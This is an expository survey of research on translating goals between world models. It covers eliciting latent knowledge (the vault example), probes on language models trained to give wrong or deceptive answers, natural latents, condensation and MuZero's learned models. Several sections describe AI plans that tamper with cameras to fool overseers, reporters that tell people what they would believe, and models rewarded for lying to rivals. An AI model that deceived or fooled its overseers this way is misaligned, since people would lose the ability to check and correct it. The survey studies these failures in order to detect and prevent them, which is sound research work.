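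This makes it hard to say what an AI should optimise on a person's behalf. If it learns from how the person ranks pictures of possible worlds, it may learn that mass killings are acceptable as long as they stay out of the news. If it asks the person to rank its actions instead, the person can't predict their consequences, and some actions won't fit the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't fit the model of someone from a premodern society.

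An AI also can't infer everything people value from their behaviour. People may value the happiness of strangers they will never affect, but none of their choices will reveal how much they care. This would be true even if people were perfectly rational.

Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that used this person's model of the world would predict badly, but a better model would contain nothing for the goal to refer to. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) treats such goals as a separate problem from changes in a model's level of detail, and gives the example of an agent whose task is to find a sister who doesn't exist. A better translation map wouldn't help with either goal.

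Trees are more promising because you can learn something about other trees by examining one, so an agent with a very different model would still gain by recognising the pattern. The pointers problem is to say when a latent variable in one model corresponds to something in the world or in another model, and what it corresponds to. The later discussion of natural latents covers the conditions under which two models must agree on such variables.

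### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, turned the problem into one about training. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the cameras will show. The AI searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

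Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others might replace it with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly in such cases must somehow represent the fake or the screen, even though the video doesn't reveal it. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They hope that a reporter trained on simple plans, for which people can supply the right answers, will also be right about complicated ones.

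Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is. For instance, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator searches those positions for the diamond. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video, and gives the answer a person would reach after seeing them.

To see why training can't separate them, write z for the predictor's internal state, d(z) for the answer that a correct translation would give, v(z) for what a person sees, and h(v) for what the person concludes from it. The training set contains only cases that people judge correctly, so in every one of them

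d(z) = h(v(z)).

Both reporters therefore make no errors, so they score equally on any measure based on their answers. Adding more cases that people can check doesn't help, because the equation holds for those too. Labeling mistakes make things worse, because if people overlook the tampering in one example out of a hundred, the human simulator matches all the labels and the direct translator matches only 99%.

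In Blackwell's terms, a human simulator's answer is a garbling of z, since it is computed from v(z) alone. The state z can be sufficient for whether the diamond is there even when v(z) is not. During training both are sufficient, so the reporter can discard the rest of z without losing accuracy.

Suppose one in ten of the plans with a good predicted video swaps the diamond for a fake that looks identical. Carrying out a plan is worth 1 if the diamond stays and −20 if it is gone, and refusing is worth 0. An owner with a direct translator carries out only the safe plans and earns 0.9 on average. An owner who can't tell the plans apart, but knows the one-in-ten rate, refuses them all and earns 0, so the loss from coarse-graining is 0.9. An owner who trusts a human simulator carries out every plan and earns 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, which is worse than having no reporter. The rate may also exceed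 one in ten, because the AI searches for plans that look good and tampering is one way to make a plan look good.

### Better data and better penalties

Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would work no matter how the predictor represented the world. They proposed one method after another and tried to describe a case in which each would fail.

One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. If the camera has a hundred flaws that people could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observers don't consider, a reporter that imitates the observers will be wrong. But a reporter that reasons more thoroughly within the human model could check all hundred flaws and match every label. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

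AI assistants could teach people that physics. However, training an AI to explain a discovery may take far more computation than training one to use it. People could also adopt the best predictive model without waiting for anyone to explain it. That model might have no "diamond" or "robber" in it, and people would then face an ontological crisis of their own.

Other proposals leave the data alone and penalise some feature of the human simulator:

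- Penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only definitions of the relevant concepts. But the definitions can get longer as the predictor grows, whereas the model of human reasoning stays the same size.
- Penalise computation. A translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a simulator has to reason from the video afresh. Christiano and colleagues found this more hopeful, but it requires training questions on which simulating a person is expensive.
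- Penalise reading the predictor's last steps, where it works out the video. A robber may disable the camera before deciding whether to steal. The reporter can then tell that people will see nothing wrong before the predictor has settled whether the diamond will be gone, so a bad reporter can answer early too.
- Penalise inconsistent answers across similar cases. A bad reporter may learn to look consistent instead.

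Entrants in a later competition suggested comparing two worlds with identical videos, one with the diamond in place and one with a hacked camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator must give the same answer in both. But rewarding different answers could also favour a reporter that picked up some irrelevant difference between the worlds. The Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes checking whether the predictor's forecast of a visible diamond arises for the usual reason, without asking the predictor anything.

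None of these arguments shows that the problem is unsolvable. Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that a method exists for the worst case.

### Probes on models trained to give wrong answers

Experiments on this problem need a model whose internal state contains the right answer while its output is wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight language models on each of twelve tasks. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, models prompted with Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

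The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe thus recovered about three-quarters of the gap:

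| Probe | Training questions | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers, comparing "true" and "false" versions of each question | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| Trained on answers, one version of each question | Alice's easy ones | 68% |
| Unsupervised search for a consistent direction | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Unsupervised search for a consistent direction | All | 15% |

The unsupervised method looks for a score that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, and needs labels only to decide which end of the score means "true". In principle it could learn from questions nobody can answer, but it did much worse when the researchers included them.

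The averages combine very different results across tasks. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere but only 40% on science questions. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues also compared their probes with random ones and found that directions which track the truth reasonably well are fairly common, so a good score doesn't prove that a method found an unusual direction.

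An anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The names may have made this easier, and a real vault would have no such label to show when its owner was about to be misled.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internal state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) adds further ways of questioning, such as having the model write the user's side of the conversation. But a secret word is an easier target than a stolen diamond, because an investigator can check a candidate word against the hints.

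### From easy cases to hard ones

Later work found that probes often fail to carry over to new tasks or unfamiliar wording. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes transferred among three collections of factual questions but mostly not between different kinds of task, and probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely different parts of the model's internal state. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes got steadily worse as a statement's wording moved away from what the model had seen in training, even when the model could answer the question.

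A probe can fail because the model doesn't have the answer or because the probe reads the wrong thing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) helps separate these explanations. Probes trained on simple facts did poorly on harder factual tasks, whatever the prompt. But when probes were trained directly on two of the harder tasks, they scored about 1.0 on one task and about 0.8 on the other, which involved counting over a list of cities. Much of the information was therefore in the model, but the probes trained on simple facts missed it.

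*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same pattern for lies. Probes trained on one of five types of truth also worked on the others, but they didn't detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance. A probe trained on every type did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed, but training on a single type didn't find it.

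The most prominent difference between two statements may also be something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and had a character in the prompt agree with one at random. They tested prompting methods, unsupervised probes and a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers. They compared these with random probes as a lower reference point and methods given the correct labels as an upper one. Performance fell when the character's opinion was present. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

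The same researchers tried training sets with almost no false or malicious examples, and also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method was reliable across these tests, and combining methods helped only partly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related failure in probes limited to the labels "true" and "false", which confidently applied one of them to statements that were neither.

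Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reproduced the vault's ambiguity almost exactly. A model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt and learns through rewards in training to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the rewarded answer always match, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be measuring either. On the final layer of one such model, this probe scored 0.006 on rival prompts, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same internal states.

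In another model, two probes that were both perfect with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials with rivals. The researcher could not have known from the ally data which probe to trust. Reversing the scores of a probe that fails with rivals wouldn't help, because it would then be wrong about allies.

The experiment has limits. The probe trained on both had about twice as many examples. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. No model deceived reliably when it had to infer the bit. The remedy used correct labels from trials with rivals, but the owner of the vault has no such labels for plans that nobody can check.

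### Whether good translation comes by default

Some optimists think training on easy questions may be enough. The predictor already needs to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate that understanding into words. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, but not safe to rely on. Other optimists expect the problem to arise only with AIs far beyond human ability, and hope weaker AIs will have helped solve it by then.

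The Alice and Bob experiments offer some support. Probes that were never trained on Bob's questions still recovered most of the gap, and they recovered more of it in more capable models. In Jayabahu's experiment, even the probes that ended up reversed were perfect at earlier layers. A linear probe is also far too simple to simulate a person, so it can read out what people would believe only if the model already represents it. A language model trained on human writing may well represent it.

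To test the optimists' view, researchers can train a reporter only on cases that people can check, then test it without further training on cases where people would be fooled. They can also train a second reporter on the correct answers to those harder cases. If both do badly, the model may not have had the answer. If only the second does well, the model had the information, but the first reporter did not learn to translate it by default. By this test, the results with Bob are encouraging, but those with counting and with rivals are evidence against the optimists' view, at least for simple probes.

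It would count more heavily against them if the difference between the two reporters grew as models became more capable. The evidence is mixed. Mallen and colleagues saw transfer improve with capability, but *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* suggests that larger models may represent truth less robustly. All of these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know, because otherwise they couldn't score the probes. A reporter that did well on all of them could still have learned to report what the best-informed humans would say.

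## Two models with different hidden variables: natural latents

Testing probes on existing networks can't show which concepts the next network will contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that every accurate model of a certain kind must contain. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X and Y, but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses. If it is, the function is a translation map from Bob's states to Alice's, and composing it with a goal defined on her variable carries that goal over to his model, as in the corridor.

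### Two pots from one firing

Suppose a potter fires two pots a day from the same clay, which is equally likely to be red or grey. The potter tosses a coin for each pot to choose a blue or green glaze. X is the first pot and Y the second. Alice uses one latent variable, the clay, to explain why the pots are alike. Bob's latent variable is the day's supplier, who is equally likely to be any of four. Two of the suppliers sell red clay and two sell grey. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the pots, and Alice's variable is a function of Bob's because the supplier determines the clay.

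Wentworth and Lorell's answer uses two conditions. A latent variable mediates between X and Y if X and Y are independent given its value. It is redundant if either X or Y alone is enough to determine it. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The clay is a natural latent. It mediates because the only other differences between pots come from separate coin tosses, and it is redundant because either pot shows which clay the potter used. The supplier mediates but isn't redundant, since a red pot could come from either of two suppliers.

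A natural latent is a function of every latent variable that mediates. To prove this, let A be Alice's natural latent and B be Bob's mediating variable. Since A is redundant, A = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g. Because B mediates, X and Y are independent given any fixed value of B, and so are f(X) and g(Y). Let q be the probability, given that value of B, that A takes some particular value. The probability that f(X) and g(Y) both take it is q², because they are independent, but it is also q, because they are always equal. So q is 0 or 1, and each value of B determines the value of A.

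Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use X itself as his latent variable, since X trivially mediates between itself and Y. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of X. Bob could also use Y, so her variable must be a function of Y too.

The proof doesn't require A to mediate. A person's concept therefore carries over to an AI's model if the concept is redundant and the AI's latent variables mediate. If the concept also mediates, it is the most detailed concept with this guarantee, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same observations are functions of each other, so they differ only in their labels.

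The theorem guarantees that a function exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute it efficiently. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X and Y.

### What the shared variable leaves out

A natural latent is the smallest summary of X that is sufficient for Y, because any other such summary also mediates between X and Y and therefore determines the natural latent. Someone who has seen the first pot and has to bet on the second needs to remember only the clay.

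A collector who earns 1 for correctly naming the first pot's glaze does need to remember more than the clay. A collector who remembers the whole pot always earns 1, while one who remembers only the clay earns 1/2 on average. The clay translates perfectly between Alice's model and Bob's, so a variable can be translatable without preserving everything an agent needs for its goal.

A goal can also depend on a variable that isn't redundant. If Bob wants to avoid one of the two red-clay suppliers, nothing in Alice's model corresponds to his goal, even though they agree about every pot. In a LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant calls this the remaining challenge, because people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. The diamond behind a tampered camera is an example.

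### Two fields beside a river

Suppose two fields each flood in half of all springs, and in nine years out of ten either both flood or neither does. Alice's latent variable is the state of the north field, which she thinks affects the south field. Bob's is the state of the south field. Carol's is the level of a river, which she thinks is equally likely to be high or low. In her model, each field independently has a 0.053 probability of flooding when the river is low or staying dry when it is high, so the fields differ with probability 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or about 0.1. All three agents predict the same floods, and each variable mediates between the fields, meaning that the fields are independent given its value.

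None of these variables is redundant. Knowing the south field leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the north field, and knowing either field leaves 0.298 bits about the river. No other variable would work either. The south field can be flooded or dry whatever the state of the north field, so any variable that each field determines on its own must be constant, and a constant can't explain why the fields usually match.

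If Carol wanted to send a boat out only when the river is high, Alice and Bob would have no variable for defining her goal. Seeing both fields wouldn't always help, because when the fields differ, the river is equally likely to be high or low.

*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026), a LessWrong post, uses the same 90% example to compare three measures of what two observations have in common:

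| Bits | Pots | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a variable determined by each observation can carry | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information between the observations | 1 | 0.531 |
| Least that a mediating variable must carry about them | 1 | 0.873 |

An exact natural latent exists only if all three figures are equal, which is rare. If the potter chooses the second pot's clay with a fresh coin toss on one day in a hundred, every combination of clays becomes possible. The first figure then drops from 1 to 0, although the mutual information drops only to 0.955. Using the theorem on noisy data therefore requires an approximate version of it.

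### Approximate natural latents

The mediation error of a latent variable is the mutual information that X and Y still have once we know its value. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the variable that remains after seeing only X or only Y, whichever leaves more. If B has mediation error m and A has redundancy error r, Wentworth and Lorell prove that

uncertainty about A given B ≤ m + 2r.

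To see why, suppose we know B and then also learn X. At most r bits of uncertainty about A remain. Learning X removes no more uncertainty about A than it removes about Y and A together. The joint reduction is at most m bits about Y, plus at most r bits about whatever in A remains uncertain given Y.

In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. A is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and B is the bias. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about A, so the bound on the uncertainty about A given B is about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines A exactly, so counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

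Such a bound limits how much utility an agent can lose. If at most ε bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong with probability at most ε/2. An agent that acts on the guess loses at most ε/2 times the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. Like the earlier bounds, this one gives little protection against rare events. Bob's variable could satisfy a bound of 0.02 bits and still contain no information about a fire with probability 0.001, because the fire's entropy is only 0.011 bits.

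A follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), asks how small the two errors can be at once. It measures redundancy by a remainder, which is what one observation still reveals about the latent variable after we have seen the other. For any latent variable and any pair of observations,

sum of the two remainders = information the variable carries about X and Y − mutual information of X and Y + mediation error.

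For Carol's river, this is 0.873 − 0.531 + 0 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits per field. No mediating variable carries less than 0.873 bits, so no other complete explanation of the floods has a smaller total.

For two jointly Gaussian measurements, the remainders of the simplest complete explanation approach half a bit each as the measurements become more alike, and disappear only when they are identical. Even if the explanation can be incomplete, the larger of the two kinds of error is still at least about 0.21 bits for nearly identical measurements. The coin example has a similar half-bit, because a second batch of flips halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information no matter how long the batches are.

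This limits the precision of shared concepts more than their usefulness. As the batches grow, the half-bit of uncertainty concerns ever finer digits of the bias. With batches of 100,000 flips, the uncertainty about which side came up more often would be only about 0.006 bits. But knowing only which side is more common does not fully explain why the two batches are alike, so this coarser latent reduces the redundancy error but increases the mediation error.

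### Agents that almost agree

The theorem assumes that the agents' predictions are identical. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) had already shown that agents' latent variables can be very different when their predictions are only close. Suppose Alice is almost certain that a million-bit message passes through a channel unchanged, while Bob is almost certain that only unrelated noise comes out. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Alice's latent variable is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is a constant, which contains no information, yet each is natural in its own model to within about a billionth of a bit.

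A commenter doubted that this was a fault, because a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Bob should change his mind quickly too. If the first 50 bits came through correctly, he would think both hypotheses equally likely, and after 60 correct bits he would be almost sure that the channel worked. The commenter also suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent variable for each hypothesis and weigh the hypotheses against each other.

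Wentworth and Lorell's fix is to construct the latent variable by resampling each observation given the others. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values to expect, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. A later post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), considers a weighted mixture of several models. If a latent variable stays approximately natural as the weights change, it is also approximately natural in each model. This would suit an agent that expects to revise its model, but the mixture must already include the relevant models.

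### Why expect natural latents at all

Work on natural latents grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a short summary of one part of the world usually contains the information about it that matters far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones.

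Temperature is a good example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature precisely from any sizeable region. Once we know it, the exact motion of molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in a distant one. The same can happen over time if part of a system's state persists while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. For a fly in one of two closed rooms, the room is a natural latent between its position now and its position an hour later. An agent needs the fly's exact position to swat it now, but only needs to remember which room it was in to find it an hour later.

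Wentworth and Lorell point out, as evidence of convergence, that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find human concepts inside neural networks, and that engineers can merge separately tuned networks. These observations make shared concepts likely in practice, but they don't show that natural latents are the reason.

*Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the hypothesis, arguing that different systems need not converge on the same abstractions. The theorem is compatible with a good deal of divergence because it covers only agents that make the same predictions about the same observations and whose variables mediate. The robots that remembered a password or a radio channel had to choose well with a small memory. They did not have to explain how two observations were connected, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree. Critics of Wentworth's earlier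 work also objected that a central theorem required infinitely many variables, but the 2025 theorem needs only two.

### Condensation: notebooks with tags

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also concerns when two agents must arrive at the same latent variables, but it allows many variables at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks several questions together, and the clerk fetches every notebook with any relevant tag. A good filing system minimises the text fetched, whereas ordinary compression would minimise the total text stored, which could leave everything in one unreadable block.

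Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small example with words, which we can restate with three pots from one firing:

| Filing system | Bits fetched for one pot | For two pots | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notebook for each whole pot | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for the clay, one for each glaze | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Information in the answer | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The second system is a perfect condensation, because answering any set of questions requires reading exactly as many bits as the answer contains. A notebook's tags matter as well as its contents. If the clay notebook had tags for only the second and third pots, the first pot's notebook would need its own copy of the clay, and answering a question about the first two pots would require reading 4 bits.

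Two perfect condensations of the same observations must largely agree. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* that each variable in one is a function of the variables in the other that have at least the same tags. They show that the agreement of natural latents is the special case with a single shared variable. Condensation also keeps each glaze in its own notebook, which preserves the collector's goal. It doesn't preserve Bob's supplier, because recording the supplier in place of the clay would make every answer require one more bit.

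The two fields have no perfect condensation. With separate notebooks, answering a question about both fields requires reading 2 bits to get 1.469 bits of information. Putting Carol's river in a shared notebook reduces the reading for both fields to 1.596 bits, but increases the reading for one field from 1 bit to 1.298.

In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) therefore studies a weaker condition, under which any large enough group of the relevant observations nearly determines a latent variable. If the variables' tags are different enough, two such condensations should match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of variables in one should determine each variable in the other. Eisenstat's example uses sums of biased dice, and he asks for less artificial examples. In a visual scene, one variable might describe a tree and another a branch. If the branch is a large part of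 the tree, an observer may have to see the branch to know the tree's shape, and the condition then fails to separate the two variables.

Demski adds that condensation ignores how much computation is required, and that even approximately perfect condensations don't always exist. A commenter asked why the theory should give hope for interpreting AI systems. Demski replied that proving agreement under some conditions is some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways. The commenter asked how strong that evidence was, and was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, because they often need questionable assumptions and ignore how much computation is required.

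### Trying it on trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell report no experiments on trained networks. The corridor section described probes that transferred between language models. That result is consistent with their theory, but those experiments did not test for mediation or redundancy.

Kirchner computed a condensation score for features from a small transformer and from GPT-2 small, an early language model. The score measures how many bits a set of features saves compared with storing each word separately. Kirchner compared sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis and with random directions. A sparse autoencoder describes each internal state with a few active features out of many, while principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation.

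On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving. It scored best when each feature was active 15% of the time, the true frequency of the planted concepts. It also beat the other methods on the opening words of children's stories, but by smaller margins. On random passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately.

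Principal component analysis clearly did best on a task in which GPT-2 was given five random words, followed by the first one again, and had to predict the second. The shared information was which of 50 possible words came first. The sparse autoencoder's best features each responded to a single word and were active about 2% of the time, so four of them could carry only about 0.56 bits. The four best principal components were each active for about 20% of the words and could carry up to 2.9 bits. A method can therefore find accurate, readable concepts and still divide up the information badly.

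Kirchner points out that these results rank methods of extracting features and do not test the agreement theorem. A first test would be to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and see whether they learn the same concepts with the same tags. Both would be trained on the same network's activations, so even a positive result would not show whether two networks with different training share those concepts.

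## What trained networks keep: planners and next-token predictors

Two networks can observe the same world but represent it differently because they were trained for different objectives. A network trained to plan can merge some states that a network trained to predict text must distinguish, and vice versa. For each objective, researchers can use theory to identify which distinctions a network needs to do well, and experiments to test which ones it has kept.

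### Planners that predict reward and value

DeepMind's MuZero (2020) reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without a simulator of the rules. It uses three networks. The first turns the current board or screen into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts the value of a hidden state and which actions look promising there. MuZero plans by searching through sequences of actions, moving from one hidden state to the next. Training compares its predictions of rewards, values and actions with the results of play and search. Training never compares a hidden state with the board or screen, so the network can drop any detail that doesn't help with those predictions.

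In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define what such a model has to get right. A planning update takes a policy and a function that assigns a value to each state. It computes a new value for each state by adding the policy's expected reward for one step to the discounted average value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets, even if they differ in every other way.

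For example, with free repairs and visible cracks, the pump discussed earlier was worth 9.17 when healthy, 8.26 when cracked and 0 when failed. Running a healthy pump leaves it healthy with probability 0.9 and cracks it with probability 0.1, so the next state is worth 0.9 × 9.17 + 0.1 × 8.26 = 9.08 on average. Suppose that in a false model, a healthy pump never cracks but fails outright with probability 0.01. The next state is then worth 0.99 × 9.17 on average, which is also 9.08. If the false model is right about everything else, it is value equivalent to the real pump for these values and every policy, and an agent that plans with it finds the best policy.

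The false model gives the wrong values for other policies. If the agent never repairs the pump, a healthy one is worth 6.12, but the false model gives 9.17 because it contains no cracks. Suppose the repair shop closes and someone offers 8 for a healthy pump. The owner should sell, but an owner who relies on the false model keeps the pump and loses 1.88.

Adding functions to the set rules out false models. The probabilities of the three possible next states have to sum to 1, which leaves two free numbers for each state and action. For running a healthy pump, requiring the right update for the values above fixes one of these numbers, and requiring it for the values under "never repair" fixes the other, so only the true probabilities remain. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only a perfect one is left.

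They also compared value-equivalent training with the usual method of fitting a model to observed transitions. In each test, they collected data by acting at random, trained a model of limited capacity and used it to find a policy. In a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, and the advantage was largest when capacity was most limited. A model fitted to transitions uses some of its capacity on differences that don't affect value.

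*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model assign each policy in a set its true long-run value. If the set includes every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the world. Such a model can still be wrong about how the background of an image changes, provided that no policy's value depends on the background. This is the condition in the second row of the earlier table of groupings, where members of a group share action values under every policy. Leaving a single policy out of the set removes the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

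Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss lowers an upper bound on the model's error in these values. But MuZero trains on the policies it has followed, while planning is useful mainly for finding better policies.

### MuZero away from its usual play

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model could evaluate policies unlike those that generated its training data. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions would actually earn.

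Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate only over short horizons, and the errors grew as the horizon lengthened to five or ten steps. Across all possible sequences of eight actions in the pole task and four in the others, the model predicted reward less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the pole and spacecraft tasks. Searching further with such a model may not help an agent find a better policy, because the model may not predict that policy's higher reward.

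To see how much this mattered, He and colleagues removed the learned suggestions about which actions to try first, so that the search treated all actions alike. They also replaced the learned values at the ends of the search with simulated play inside the model. This search worked far better with the true model than with the learned one, which gave some success on the pole task but failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. Restoring the suggestions helped, partly because they kept the search among actions for which the learned model was more accurate. In Breakout, though, planning with the learned model still did no better than following the suggestions without planning.

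The experiment shows that training for value equivalence may not produce a value-equivalent model. It covered only small tasks without randomness and the original training method, so it doesn't show how planners with other training losses behave.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied why MuZero plays well despite these errors. They trained agents on two board games and three Atari games, with a decoder to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state. The reconstructions became less accurate as the model predicted further ahead, and were worse for Atari than for the board games. But a search averages the values of many predicted states. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled, so the averages were much more accurate than single values. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

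Longer searches improved play in Go and Gomoku (five in a row). They made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors had built up.

In Gomoku, MuZero's hidden state can lose the positions of the stones and still encode who won, which is the kind of coarse-graining that value training allows. MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of a game, into positions that can't occur. The boards reconstructed from the hidden state become blurry there, but the predicted values stay accurate for about ten more moves.

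The reconstructions are an imperfect guide to what an ordinary MuZero keeps. The decoder was part of the training, which encouraged the networks to store visual detail. The decoder also failed to show the ball in Breakout, yet the agent averaged about 359 points in a game that depends on hitting it. The agent was probably tracking the ball in a form that the decoder didn't recover.

MuZero's training loss can be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one, according to *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025). The problem arises if the model samples its next state from a distribution, as in some later versions of MuZero. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability. Training draws one next state from the model and one from the world, and squares the difference in value.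 A correct model has an average loss of 50, because the two draws differ by 10 half the time. A model that always predicts a state worth 4 has a lower average loss, (16 + 36)/2 = 26, even though the true average value is 5. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the variance of the model's predicted values. That variance is 25 for the correct model and 0 for the other, so the correct model's loss falls to 25 while the other's stays at 26.

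The same loss can also merge states that differ in value. Even if the model is perfect, comparing independent draws pulls the values of both possible next states, one good and one bad, towards 5. The correction doesn't fix this, and Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning values separately with the standard method, which compares each state with the states that actually followed it. The original MuZero avoids the problem because it predicts a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can give correct values one step ahead even when the environment is random. For instance, it could predict an invented hidden state worth 5.

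### What next-token training requires

Training scores a language model on the probability it gives to the next token, a word or part of a word. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) works out which states of the world a network can merge without worsening its score. In this theory, each state determines the probability of every possible next token in each context (the text so far). The training ecology is the mix of contexts in training.

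Suppose a network groups states and knows only which group it is in. Its best forecast is then the average of the forecasts for the group's members, weighted by their probabilities. Its expected loss is

loss with the exact state + average divergence within groups.

The divergence within a group is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each member's forecast to the group's forecast, and the formula averages it over groups and training contexts. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all members have the same forecast. The excess loss is therefore zero exactly when the network separates any two states whose forecasts differ in some training context. This is the rule for a single choice, with forecasts in place of actions. Each state has only one best forecast under this scoring, so members of a group share one only if their forecasts are identical.

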